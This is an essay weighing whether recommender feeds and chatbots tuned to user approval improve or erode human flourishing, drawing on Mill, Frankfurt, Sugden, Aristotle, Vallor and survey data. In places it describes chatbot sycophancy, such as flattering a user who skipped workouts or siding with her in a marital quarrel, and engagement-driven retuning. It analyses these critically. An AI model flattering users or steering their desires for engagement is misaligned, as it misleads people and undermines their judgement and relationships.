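# Do AI Systems That Serve Our Desires Help or Harm Human Flourishing?

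## How AI systems reflect and change what people want

Recommender systems and chatbots are the two forms of artificial intelligence that most people use in daily life. A recommender system selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answers questions in ordinary language, using a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from an enormous number of examples. Both learn from people's responses. A feed learns mostly from what users click and watch, and a chatbot learns partly from which answers people approve of. Both then supply more of what got those responses. Whether this makes people's lives better or worse depends partly on whether the systems only supply what people already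 want or also change what they want.

AI systems that respond to what people want reach a great many people. Meta's apps (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp) averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, as Veiga reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Two of those apps are mainly for messaging, so the number who scroll a feed is probably lower. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. The company has in the past counted logins and browser cookies, so someone with two accounts can be counted twice, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) found no reliable public estimate of how many separate people the figure represents.

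### From clicks to a ranking

Most feeds go through roughly four stages each time someone opens the app. The platform removes items that break its rules. It then makes a quick, rough selection from what remains, which can be billions of items according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). A slower, more thorough model scores each selected item for this user. Finally, the software adjusts the order, for instance to keep one creator from filling the whole screen.

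The social network X has published much of its code, so outsiders can study in some detail how it chooses which posts to show. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version of the code backwards from the finished timeline. The system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and scores them by how the user will probably react. It drops posts that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged by X as unsafe, and mixes in advertisements.

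Platforms use clicks to score posts. For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, based on her own history and that of people who have behaved similarly. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical essay on feeds and authenticity, cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on the underlying idea, which is to look at how people with comparable habits reacted to comparable posts in the past. The platform multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.

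The weights given to different reactions strongly affect which posts rank highest. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that in the 2023 version of X's system, a predicted reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a post that shows how to do a squat safely, and a 1% chance of replying to it. She has a 5% chance of liking a post that calls jogging a waste of time, and a 10% chance of replying, probably to object. Counting only likes and replies, the squat post scores 0.235 and the jogging post 1.375, almost six times as much. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, the ranking also depends on the company's judgement that a reply, including an objection, should count as much as 27 likes.

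X replaced this system in January 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade site for online advertisers. The newer code predicts 15 reactions, which PPC Land reported include blocking, muting and reporting as well as likes and replies. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release omitted the weights.

Users can influence their feeds without pressing anything. Boeker and Urman found in 2022 that watching at least a quarter of a TikTok video significantly affected what the app recommended next, and *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) builds this finding into its simulation. Engagement optimisation means choosing outputs to maximise clicks, time spent, return visits and similar behaviour. No large platform optimises only for engagement. A simplified scoring formula that Brown takes from Thorburn and colleagues adds points for likes, comments, shares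 and viewing time, and subtracts them for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news.

### How approval trains a chatbot

The developer of a chatbot first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This makes the model fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but its answers are not reliably useful, so the developer then trains it on examples of good replies. Next, the model generates two or more answers to the same question, and a person picks the best. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores new answers from the chatbot, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

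Besides training models on human approval, developers reward answers that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a working program, and use other AI models to grade replies against written principles. Some also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give replies.

Approval may be a better guide than clicks to what people value, because a rater stops to judge, which people often don't do when scrolling. But the rater is frequently a paid stranger who reads one exchange and never learns whether the advice worked. The rater may prefer an answer because it is right, or because it is pleasant to read and sounds confident. If answers win too often for the second reason, we would expect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case deserves.

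### Reflecting and refracting a desire

Suppose Ruth, who works at a desk and gets out of breath on the stairs, wants to get fit. She searches a video app for beginners' workouts and asks a chatbot for a training plan.

An AI system *reflects* a desire when it gives a person more of what they have asked for, clicked on or approved, without changing the desire. Ruth watches the first few workouts to the end, so the app shows her more workouts for beginners. The chatbot writes the plan she asked for, with three sessions a week. A month later she still wants what she wanted at the start, and she is better able to get it.

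An AI system *refracts* a desire when serving it leads the person to want something different, or to want the same thing more strongly. Ruth watches before-and-after transformation videos the longest, so the ranking shifts towards them. By spring she has stopped caring about the stairs and wants a flat stomach by June. She also wants the videos themselves, for an hour a night on the sofa. When she told the chatbot that she had skipped a week, it replied that she was wise to listen to her body. She liked that, and now opens it more for the reassurance than for the plan. A system that favours whatever gets a response can cause these changes without anyone at either company intending them.

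The app and the chatbot could also serve the same request well. The app might ask Ruth what she is hoping for, show her two workouts and let her set a limit on the evening's viewing. The chatbot might ask about her knees, be honest with her about a skipped week, and mention that her town has a running group. *The Model and the Tree*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains people to build AI for human flourishing, draws a similar contrast between two systems that use the same technology. When someone has watched a cooking show, one system offers reality television and the other offers guides to dishes that the person has always wanted to make.

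A system can do harm by reflecting a desire and good by refracting it. If Ruth had asked for a starvation diet, a system that faithfully reflected her request would have harmed her. If she joins the running group and discovers that she loves running, her desire will have changed, and she will be glad of it. Brown describes a similarly happy case, in which the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. The recommendations may have changed what House wanted or helped her notice it, and in real cases the two can be very hard to tell apart. An *induced preference shift* is a change in what a user wants that the system has caused, but Ruth's new interest in her stomach might equally have come from a magazine or from her sister.

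### Three accounts of a good life

Whether Ruth is better off depends on what makes a life go well. *Flourishing* is the usual word for a life going well as a whole, which on most accounts includes character, relationships and purpose as well as pleasure. It translates Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, which he understood more as the activity of living virtuously than as a feeling. Philosophers commonly distinguish three theories of wellbeing, which lead to quite different conclusions about Ruth's spring.

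According to the first theory, hedonism, wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of suffering. The hour on the sofa counts in the app's favour to the extent that Ruth enjoys it, but her envy of other people's bodies and her poor sleep afterwards count against it. The chatbot's comforting reply adds to wellbeing, and a frank one would reduce it unless frankness led to enough enjoyment later. A hedonist doesn't object to refraction in itself, but cares about the balance of pleasure and suffering over Ruth's whole life, which is hard to observe from inside an app.

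Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, however she feels about it. On this view, the plan Ruth asked for clearly benefits her. The refracted case is harder for these theories to judge. Her wish to manage the stairs has faded without being fulfilled, her wish for a flat stomach is not being met, and her wish for more videos is fulfilled every night. If every desire counts equally, a company could make its customers better off by getting them to want whatever is cheapest to supply. Many defenders find this hard to accept, so they count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed and had thought about it. This approach works only if there is some way to find out what those desires are.

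The remaining theory says that some things, usually including virtue, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this account, Ruth gains if she becomes more disciplined, learns how her body responds to training or makes friends at the running group. She loses if the chatbot's company replaces theirs, even if she never minds. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program reasons this way when it warns that very agreeable chatbots leave people with unrealistic expectations of real friends and partners, though it accepts that some uses, such as programs that teach skills to autistic children, can help. The standing objection is that somebody has to decide which things count as good, and Ruth may reasonably ask why that person's judgment should determine how she spends her evenings.

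Nobody has settled this dispute, but much practical work goes ahead anyway. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in The Gradient by writers with a background in AI research, surveys the theories and finds no consensus, but wide agreement on the ingredients: supportive relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and positive emotional experience. Flourishing questionnaires measure ingredients like these. The theories disagree mainly when the ingredients conflict, as when a pleasant answer stunts someone's growth, and the argument about AI involves many such cases.

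### Autonomy and second-order desires

A separate worry is about *autonomy*, which means governing one's life by values and reasons that one would endorse on reflection. Having plenty of options is not enough for autonomy. Ruth can close the app at any moment, but it may still determine how she spends her evenings more than she does.

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A *first-order desire* is a desire for a thing or activity, such as another video. A *second-order desire* is a desire about your own desires, such as wanting not to want another video. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up each morning, but she does not endorse that desire and truly wants to paint. Similar conflicts are common among people with phones. Brown describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow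 and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and were still using those limits in the final weeks.

*Reflective endorsement* is approval that a person still gives after informed thought. Ruth's thumbs-up at eleven at night records her approval in the moment, but not her second-order desires or what she will think in June. If she looks back then, knowing how the spring went, and is glad that the chatbot spoke to her as it did, she endorses it on reflection.

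Reflection is not a perfect test either. The Cosmos Institute's essay points out that if earlier optimisation has already shaped what people do, a system that learns from their behaviour is learning from wants they may never have endorsed. Optimisation can also shape the standards people use when they reflect. If six months of transformation videos have changed Ruth's idea of what a body should look like, she will judge the videos by a standard they helped to set, and may sincerely approve of them.

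Autonomy and wellbeing can also diverge. According to the same essay, a life in which someone else made all the right choices might be pleasant, even enviable, but it would not be one's own in the sense that matters. A hedonist can reply that if Ruth is happy, nothing has gone wrong, but those who count autonomy among the objective goods will disagree.

### Four different complaints

Critics of these systems often run together four charges that need different evidence.

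One criticism is that users become lazier. Ruth lets the chatbot plan every training session, and after a year she cannot plan one herself. Handing mental work to a tool is called *cognitive offloading*, and it is often sensible. Critics object to *deskilling*, which is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. Another criticism is that users become surer of themselves, or more self-righteous. Ruth quarrels with her husband about who minds the children while she trains, gives the chatbot her side of it, and is told that she is right. She loses no skill this way, but she may see less reason to apologise.

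Evidence that users are being manipulated does not show that they are becoming easier to manipulate. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning rather than giving them reasons. An advertisement for slimming pills that appears just when Ruth is discouraged may well be manipulation. *Manipulability* is how easily a person can be manipulated, and Ruth could see ten times as many such advertisements without becoming easier to fool, or could even grow warier. Polarisation also has two kinds that can change separately. *Affective polarisation* is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, while *issue polarisation* is how far apart they are on policy. A feed full of insulting posts might widen the gap in feeling without changing anyone's view of the tax system.

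One of these effects can occur without the others. Someone who relies on a chatbot for everything might become less skilled but also less partisan, if its answers are more moderate than what she usually reads. So a finding about how chatbots affect students' homework is poor evidence of how they affect people's politics.

Some people think the effect is mostly good. They argue that people are generally the best judges of their own lives, so a system that gives them more of what they choose will usually leave them better off. Others think the effect is mostly harmful, arguing that character and judgement grow through effort, friction and disagreement, which systems built to please tend to remove. Still others think the technology has no single tendency, and that the result depends on what a system optimises for, how much control it leaves the user, and how the user approaches it.

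## The view that serving people's desires mostly benefits them

People who think AI systems mostly do good tend to start from the fact that people choose to use them. Ruth downloaded the video app, asked the chatbot for a plan and keeps going back to both. Supporters of this view argue that adults usually know their own good best, so anyone who wants to stop a system from giving them what they choose should have to justify it. They also argue that people normally hand some of their thinking to tools, that this can make them more capable, and that chatbots give millions of people help that used to be expensive. Because critics have predicted ruin from one new medium after another, supporters think the critics' predictions about this one deserve some suspicion.

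### Who should judge what is good for Ruth

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion on an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". He held this view partly because he thought that even the most ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than an outsider can. Outsiders have to rely on general rules, which may be wrong, and they will often misapply even the right ones. Ruth knows whether her knees hurt and what an evening on the sofa is worth to her after a day at a desk, while an official who thinks she watches too much does not.

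Mill's principle forbids compulsion, but it lets anyone reason with Ruth, warn her or plead with her. Mill even wished people would tell each other their faults more freely than good manners then allowed. A chatbot can therefore be frank with Ruth about a skipped week without violating the principle. Mill also limited the principle to adults, so it doesn't justify an app's treatment of a thirteen-year-old.

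He also made an exception that fits engagement optimisation. Alcohol sellers earn more when their customers drink too much, and Mill called their interest in encouraging excess "a real evil" that justifies the state in imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees. He still opposed prohibition, because the same sellers serve people who drink sensibly. A company that earns money from each extra hour Ruth watches is in much the same position as these sellers. On Mill's reasoning, the state could perhaps require the company to offer an effective time limit, but could not close the app to protect her from her own choices.

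Mill's view is also hard to reconcile with the idea that getting what one wants is enough, because he valued choice partly for the way it exercises people's abilities. He thought that judgement and self-control, like muscles, grow only with use, and that someone who lets others choose her plan of life needs no ability beyond imitation. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, try legal cases and say prayers, and thought that replacing even the half-developed people of his day with them would be a considerable loss. If Ruth follows the chatbot's plan simply because the chatbot produced it, she gets what she asked for but practises very little judgement.

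A defender can answer that Ruth did exercise judgement when she decided that planning workouts was a poor use of her effort. That seems fair for workouts, but it is less convincing if she also asks the chatbot whether to take the new job and what to say to her husband. Either way, Mill's worry does not justify taking the chatbot away from her, because he held that people are not accountable to others for their own self-development.

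### The trouble with purified preferences

Many economists accept Mill's starting point but add that people make predictable mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who have written together on how governments can steer choices without forbidding any, want to make people better off by their own standards. In practice, they judge this by the choices people would make with full information, attention and self-control. This is similar to reflective endorsement, which means what people would approve of after thinking it over.

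Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, thinks it is a mistake to treat departures from rational choice as errors and then try to reconstruct what the person would have wanted had she reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how economists do this. Sugden developed the criticism in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage* and defends it in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. Purifying someone's preferences assumes that she has an inner rational self with consistent wants, and he says nobody has given a psychological account of this self. What people want and what they think matters in life both vary with their setting, so there may be no settled answer for an expert to uncover.

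Sugden discusses an experiment in which people put a value on investments. Someone may value the same investment differently when told its final payout than when told its rate of return. If the person did not understand compound interest, the experimenters treated the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. At eleven at night, Ruth wants another video, but at breakfast she wishes she had gone to bed. By the same reasoning, a designer who builds the app around what she wants at breakfast has to explain why that preference reflects the real Ruth.

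Sugden prefers to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. A thirty-year-old choosing a pension can see that a larger one is better without knowing whether she will want to take a world cruise or leave money for stray dogs when she is seventy. Similarly, Ruth can want a wide choice of apps in January without knowing what she will want from them in June.

Sugden allows for some harmless purification. If a woman picks a yellow box because she has misremembered what is in it, we can reasonably say that she wanted the red one. So when a chatbot tells Ruth that her slimming tea does nothing, it corrects a factual mistake and leaves her wants alone. The dispute is over cases where she has made no factual mistake. Beck (2022) notes in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that some scholars find purification familiar while others call it incoherent. Sunstein answers, in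 Sugden's paraphrase, that some errors are so obvious and so serious that policymakers can act without a theory of error.

Sugden's own test is whether people admit to the mistake. Most of us would admit that we don't read the small print when we renew our insurance, so we might welcome a regulator who makes companies display the important clauses. Screen time looks like a similar case for many people, since many participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues chose binding limits on their own use. Sugden concedes that he says little in his book about self-control problems that people acknowledge having, and that he was perhaps too casual in doubting how common they are. He also did not consider what happens when a new hypermarket changes its customers' tastes and the new tastes spread to neighbours who never shopped there. Feeds plausibly do something similar, and people can end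 up using a product that they wish did not exist.

He also defines autonomy more loosely than Frankfurt's followers would, as a person's sense of being in control of what she does, whether or not she approves of the desires she acts on. Ruth may feel entirely in control while the ranking changes what she wants. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critique that draws on motivation research, calls his approach a step in the right direction but insufficient.

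Sugden offers less support for the optimistic view than he first appears to. He declines to judge people's welfare at all, so he doesn't claim that people with more options live better lives. His argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who wants to overrule Ruth for her own good, but it doesn't show whether her spring went well. Mill thought that free people tend to flourish, but he meant people whose desires were their own. He wrote that someone whose desires are not her own has no character, "no more than a steam-engine". Mill's argument therefore supports a system less the more it refracts people's desires.

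### Minds that include their tools

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that thinking can happen partly outside the head. If they are right, the complaint that a chatbot does Ruth's thinking for her wrongly assumes that all her thinking happens in her head. Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Players can turn a shape in their imagination in about a second or on the screen with a button in about three tenths of a second, and they often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would count it as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason not to count it when it happens on a screen.

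Their better-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, whereas a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Taking the notebook away would reduce what he can do, much as a brain injury would. If they are right, Ruth's needing the chatbot to plan a training week is no more a fault than her needing paper to do long multiplication.

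Whether a chatbot can be part of a person's mind depends on how the person uses it. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case: he consults the notebook constantly, he can reach it without difficulty, he automatically accepts what he reads in it, and he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. They were unsure whether the last feature is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably not qualify as part of a mind, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them.

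For many people, a chatbot on a phone now meets the conditions of constant use and easy access, but automatic acceptance is more of a problem. Otto can believe his notebook because he wrote it. A chatbot composes new sentences, some of them false, and Ruth has approved none of them in advance. If she accepts them automatically, its errors become her beliefs, as happens to a second Otto in the same paper whose notebook gives the wrong street. If she sensibly checks them, the chatbot is more like an adviser than part of her memory. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for this kind of hybrid, which they place between work that a person directs from within and the ordinary use of outside aids.

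Ruth may also become less capable on her own even as she and the chatbot together become more capable. Nyholm (2023) contrasts the hope that AI extends people's minds with the worry that people who hand over too many tasks lose chances to train their own intelligence. Clark and Chalmers would reply that brains have always developed around reliable tools, language above all, and learned to do the part that the tool doesn't. This is a good answer for skills that nobody needs unaided, but a poor one for the skill of noticing when the tool is wrong, because people need that skill most when the tool fails.

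Otto also owns his notebook, and nobody else profits from what is in it. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter as much, morally, as interfering with the person. If Ruth's chatbot really is part of her mind, a developer who retunes it to bring her back more often has altered her mind without asking. So anyone who defends chatbots as extensions of the mind should probably want strict duties for the companies that run them. Clark doesn't assume that every tool helps, and said in an interview published by Dropbox that he wanted to understand better how technologies enhance minds or fail to.

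### What people would accept to go without

Chatbots give almost anyone with a phone the kind of help that once went mainly to people who could pay for it. Personal trainers, private tutors and counsellors charge by the hour, and few people can call one at midnight. A chatbot will attempt all three jobs at any hour for little or no money. It listens patiently, whether or not that improves the user's mood, and it can sometimes talk people out of false beliefs.

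Economists have tried to measure how much it is worth to people to get what they want. *Consumer surplus* is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what she actually pays. Sales figures show almost none of this surplus for a free service, so researchers ask people how much money they would accept to give the service up.

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered about 1,900 American users of generative AI money to go without it for a month (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share of people who refused each amount to estimate a demand curve. The median value, the price at which half would refuse, was about $11 a month.

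To find the mean, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers and measured the area under it, up to $500. The area gives an average because someone who would hold out for $40 counts as a refuser at every price below $40, and so adds $40 to the total. The mean was $124.50. With 115 million adult users and twelve months in the year, the surplus comes to about $172 billion:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion

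For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier estimated the 2024 American surplus at $97 billion, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Nguyen gives $183 billion for July 2026 in the online tracker *What is generative AI worth?*. The number of users had grown since March, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

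Half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11 or less, so the typical person gets a real but modest benefit. The average is much higher, at $124.50, and much of it comes from a minority. About 12% turned down even $500, and if each of them is counted at exactly $500, they account for around $60 of the average. Some might have held out for more, so the $500 cap probably makes the average too low.

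Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when they do. In earlier experiments on digital goods, participants had something real to lose (Brynjolfsson 2025, slides). Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hypothetical answers may be biased, but they expect the bias to be similar in each survey, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level.

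The more basic problem is that the price shows how much people would mind losing the tool, and they can mind for bad reasons. A heavy smoker would want a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes. If Ruth has forgotten how to plan a session, she will ask for more to give up the chatbot, and her lost skill will appear in the figures as a benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they leave out addiction and the loss or gain of expertise.

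A defender of this view can point out that a median valuation of $11 doesn't look like mass addiction. This seems right for the typical user, but it is less reassuring about the users with the highest valuations, who account for so much of the total. Frequency of use predicted a high valuation better than anything else the researchers measured, but we would expect that whether frequent users are addicted or benefit a lot from the tool. People who used chatbots for technical help gave higher valuations, as did those who used them for company and reflection. The survey is fairly encouraging about access, since users' valuations were only weakly related to income and not clearly related to having a college degree.

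### Earlier alarms

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks, and that readers will seem wise without being so. New Scientist dates worries about cognitive offloading back at least to Socrates. If people were wrong to fear writing, perhaps they are also wrong to have similar fears about chatbots.

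*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and cinema crime dramas, and compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be happy for their child to listen to radio plays. Critics had made claims like Preston's about novels in the eighteenth century, and others later made them about comic books, television and video games.

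Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology. Politicians take up the concern and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the last technology, and they usually begin by asking whether the new one harms children in general, as if all children used it alike. Before they make much progress, a newer technology arrives and attention moves to that.

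If people become alarmed about almost every popular new medium, as this history suggests, their alarm about chatbots is little evidence that chatbots are harmful. The history is also a reason to be wary of early studies that link a technology to whatever is worrying parents at the time. But it can't show that chatbots are safe. On Orben's account, the old worries faded because people moved on, and seldom because evidence had settled them. The sample is also biased, since we call an alarm a panic only when we think it was mistaken, which leaves out alarms that proved right, such as the early warnings about cigarettes.

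Thamus may even have been right about memory. Few people in literate societies can recite an epic poem, but most of us think writing was well worth that loss. So a technology can cause the loss its critics predict and still be good for people overall. But those of us who think writing was worth it grew up reading, and we judge it by standards that writing helped to form.

A chatbot also isn't much like a novel, which has the same words for every reader. Orben would urge caution here, since new technologies tend to look unprecedented and then turn out to have more in common with earlier ones than they first seemed to. Still, a chatbot can adjust its next line to what a particular child has just said, which no radio serial did.

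Orben sees a risk in waiting, citing technology scholar David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are clear, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. But she also thinks that banning technologies until their makers prove them harmless goes too far, partly because it overlooks their benefits. Chatbot regulators will probably have to act before the evidence is clear, and some of their decisions will turn out to be wrong.

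## The view that serving people's desires wears down character

Critics of AI systems that serve desires can accept that Ruth chose the app and the chatbot, that she enjoys both, and that she would have to be paid to give them up. But they worry about the kind of person she is becoming. If she is content with the change, they think that makes it worse, because someone whose standards have slipped along with her abilities won't notice that anything is wrong.

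Most of these critics draw on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from what kind of person to be and only then asks which acts are right. Others draw on religious teaching about human nature. Their case has four main premises:

1. People acquire virtues by practising them, and systems that remove effort, waiting and disagreement remove much of the practice.
2. A person's life is her own only if she acts on desires that she endorses, and systems that predict and steer behaviour make this harder.
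3. Her satisfaction is weak evidence that all is well, because the system may have shaped the desires it satisfies.
4. Companions that always agree with her weaken her ability to live with people who don't.

The critics conclude that these systems tend to make lives worse, including the lives of people who like them. Each premise of their argument needs different evidence, and a critic could give up one and keep the rest.

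### Virtues need practice

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, compared people who theorise about virtue without practising it to patients who listen carefully to their doctor and then ignore the instructions. He reasoned that virtues are more like crafts than like sight, which we have before we use it. People become builders by building, he wrote, and "we become just by doing just acts".

He also thought that an act is fully virtuous only if the person knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. Suppose Ruth sends her husband a gracious apology that a chatbot wrote. Her husband gets an apology, but she hasn't had to work out what she did wrong or find the words for it. She did decide to apologise, which may have been the hardest part. If the chatbot instead assures her that she has nothing to apologise for, she loses the practice of making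 that decision too.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, calls the loss of such abilities *moral deskilling*. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) sets out her argument, which treats virtues as similar to practical skills. To become good at caring for sick people, a nurse needs frequent practice and patients whose reactions show her whether she is doing it well. If robots take over the caring, she loses both. In the earlier *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor argued that philosophers writing about care robots neglected what caring does for the carer. She doesn't oppose using the robots, though, because one that did the exhausting physical work could leave nurses more time and energy to comfort people. Ess, who also writes about technology and virtue, fears a further stage he calls "no-skilling", in which the settings where people might have acquired a virtue disappear.

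Vallor develops the argument in her book *The AI Mirror*, where she compares today's AI systems to mirrors that reflect what people have already thought and written. According to a review in the magazine Comment, she thinks people who let machines do their moral and political reasoning will miss the chance to get good at it. She puts much of the blame on a society that already valued efficiency above human care.

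Virtues plausibly need practice, but it is much less clear that AI removes enough of that practice to matter. Ruth will still need patience with her husband, her children and her job, whatever the chatbot does. If she spends the saved time with her children, she may even get more practice. The possible loss of practice is more worrying for people whose habits are still forming. A fifteen-year-old who has always had a chatbot write awkward messages may reach adulthood without ever having written one.

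*Rituals and Machines* also objects that treating virtue as a skill makes individuals responsible for avoiding deskilling by choosing their tools well, and to blame if they don't. It prefers a Confucian approach, in which people acquire virtues by following shared customs. If a family expects everyone to write their own thank-you notes, a child gets practice without having to consider her moral development each time.

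### Which desire wins

Someone with a second-order desire may want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* gives the example, from Frankfurt, of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take drugs. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, therefore used *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you. An unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to stop, but his craving moves him instead. According to a course page from Pomona College, his will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants. Frankfurt called someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him a *wanton*.

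When Ruth starts another video at eleven at night, wishing she would go to bed, she is a little like the unwilling addict. A ranking system that learns only from viewing records which desire she acted on, but not which one she wanted to act on, so its designers have in effect built it for wantons, who don't care which of their desires they act on.

The Cosmos Institute objects more broadly that the user becomes "the site of optimization rather than its author". It thinks better goals wouldn't solve this, because a system that aimed at Ruth's flourishing would still be optimizing her. It also argues that suggestions which continuously adapt to her are harder to avoid than a salad bar, and that she is less likely to deliberate when a good-enough option is already in front of her. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people value and learn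 it mainly from their behaviour. The Institute, which favours systems that return judgement to the user, likes the uncertainty. But it objects that behaviour shows who Ruth has been, and she may be trying to become someone else.

Being worked on doesn't seem enough to take away Ruth's autonomy. A running coach works on her too, but she can ask him what his aims are, argue with him and sack him. The Institute's own distinction between tools that extend deliberation and tools that replace it seems more useful. A map extends it, and a chatbot that makes decisions for her replaces it. But the same chatbot can extend it if Ruth asks for the best case against taking the new job instead of asking whether to take it.

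Frankfurt's account also has a well-known gap. Something shaped Ruth's second-order desires too, and if they need backing from third-order desires, the series never ends. Some philosophers therefore ask how a desire formed, and whether the person would have objected if she had seen it happening. Ruth might well have objected if she had known the app was showing her flat stomachs because she had lingered on a few. Ellie House, whose Netflix recommendations may have helped her realise she was bisexual, perhaps would not have objected. This seems a better test than whether Ruth approves now, but it requires guessing what she would have thought.

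### When satisfaction proves little

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox feels no frustration, but he still seems to lose something by going without. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that unconsciously shift to fit what a person can get. He asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options may have produced them.

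The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea in *Women and Human Development* (2000), which discusses the lives of poor women in India. One of them, Jayamma, had carried bricks at a kiln for many years, for less than the men earned and with no prospect of promotion, and she seemed to accept this as the way things were. Little was wrong if her own satisfaction was the measure, but Nussbaum used a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, thinking for herself and forming attachments to others.

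The same doubt applies to surveys of AI users. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans said AI had influenced their lives positively overall, and only about 4% said its influence had been negative. A critic can object that people would probably give much the same answers if AI had lowered their standards.

Elster's idea fits some users better than others. The fox had too few options, whereas a feed offers Ruth more than she could watch in a lifetime. If the feed has changed what she wants, it did so by selection and repetition, which is closer to advertising than to sour grapes. The idea is a much better fit for a lonely man who gives up hope of making friends, downloads a companion app and concludes that friends were always overrated. Elster thought that an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option comes back, while one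 that comes from experience tends to last. If the man's neighbours started inviting him round, his response would help show which kind of preference he had.

Even where the idea fits, it only weakens the evidence that people are doing well, without providing evidence that they are doing badly. Outside influences can also produce discontent. For example, people who have read a lot about phone addiction may feel guilty about harmless evenings on their phones. Most adults formed their ideas of a good life well before they had chatbots. So the 79% figure deserves some weight, particularly for people who have other options and know about them.

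### Company that always agrees

Tyler VanderWeele and Jonathan Teubner, of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, are especially worried about relational chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or romantic partners. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (2026) cites surveys in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 33% used one for social interaction and relationships. VanderWeele and Teubner accept that a companion may relieve loneliness for a while, but they expect that in the longer run it will leave users with less time for other people, less reason to seek them out and, as the Program has warned, unrealistic expectations of them. Relational chatbots could also harm people who never use them, if fewer of those around them are able or willing to be friends. They want developers to discontinue most or all of these products.

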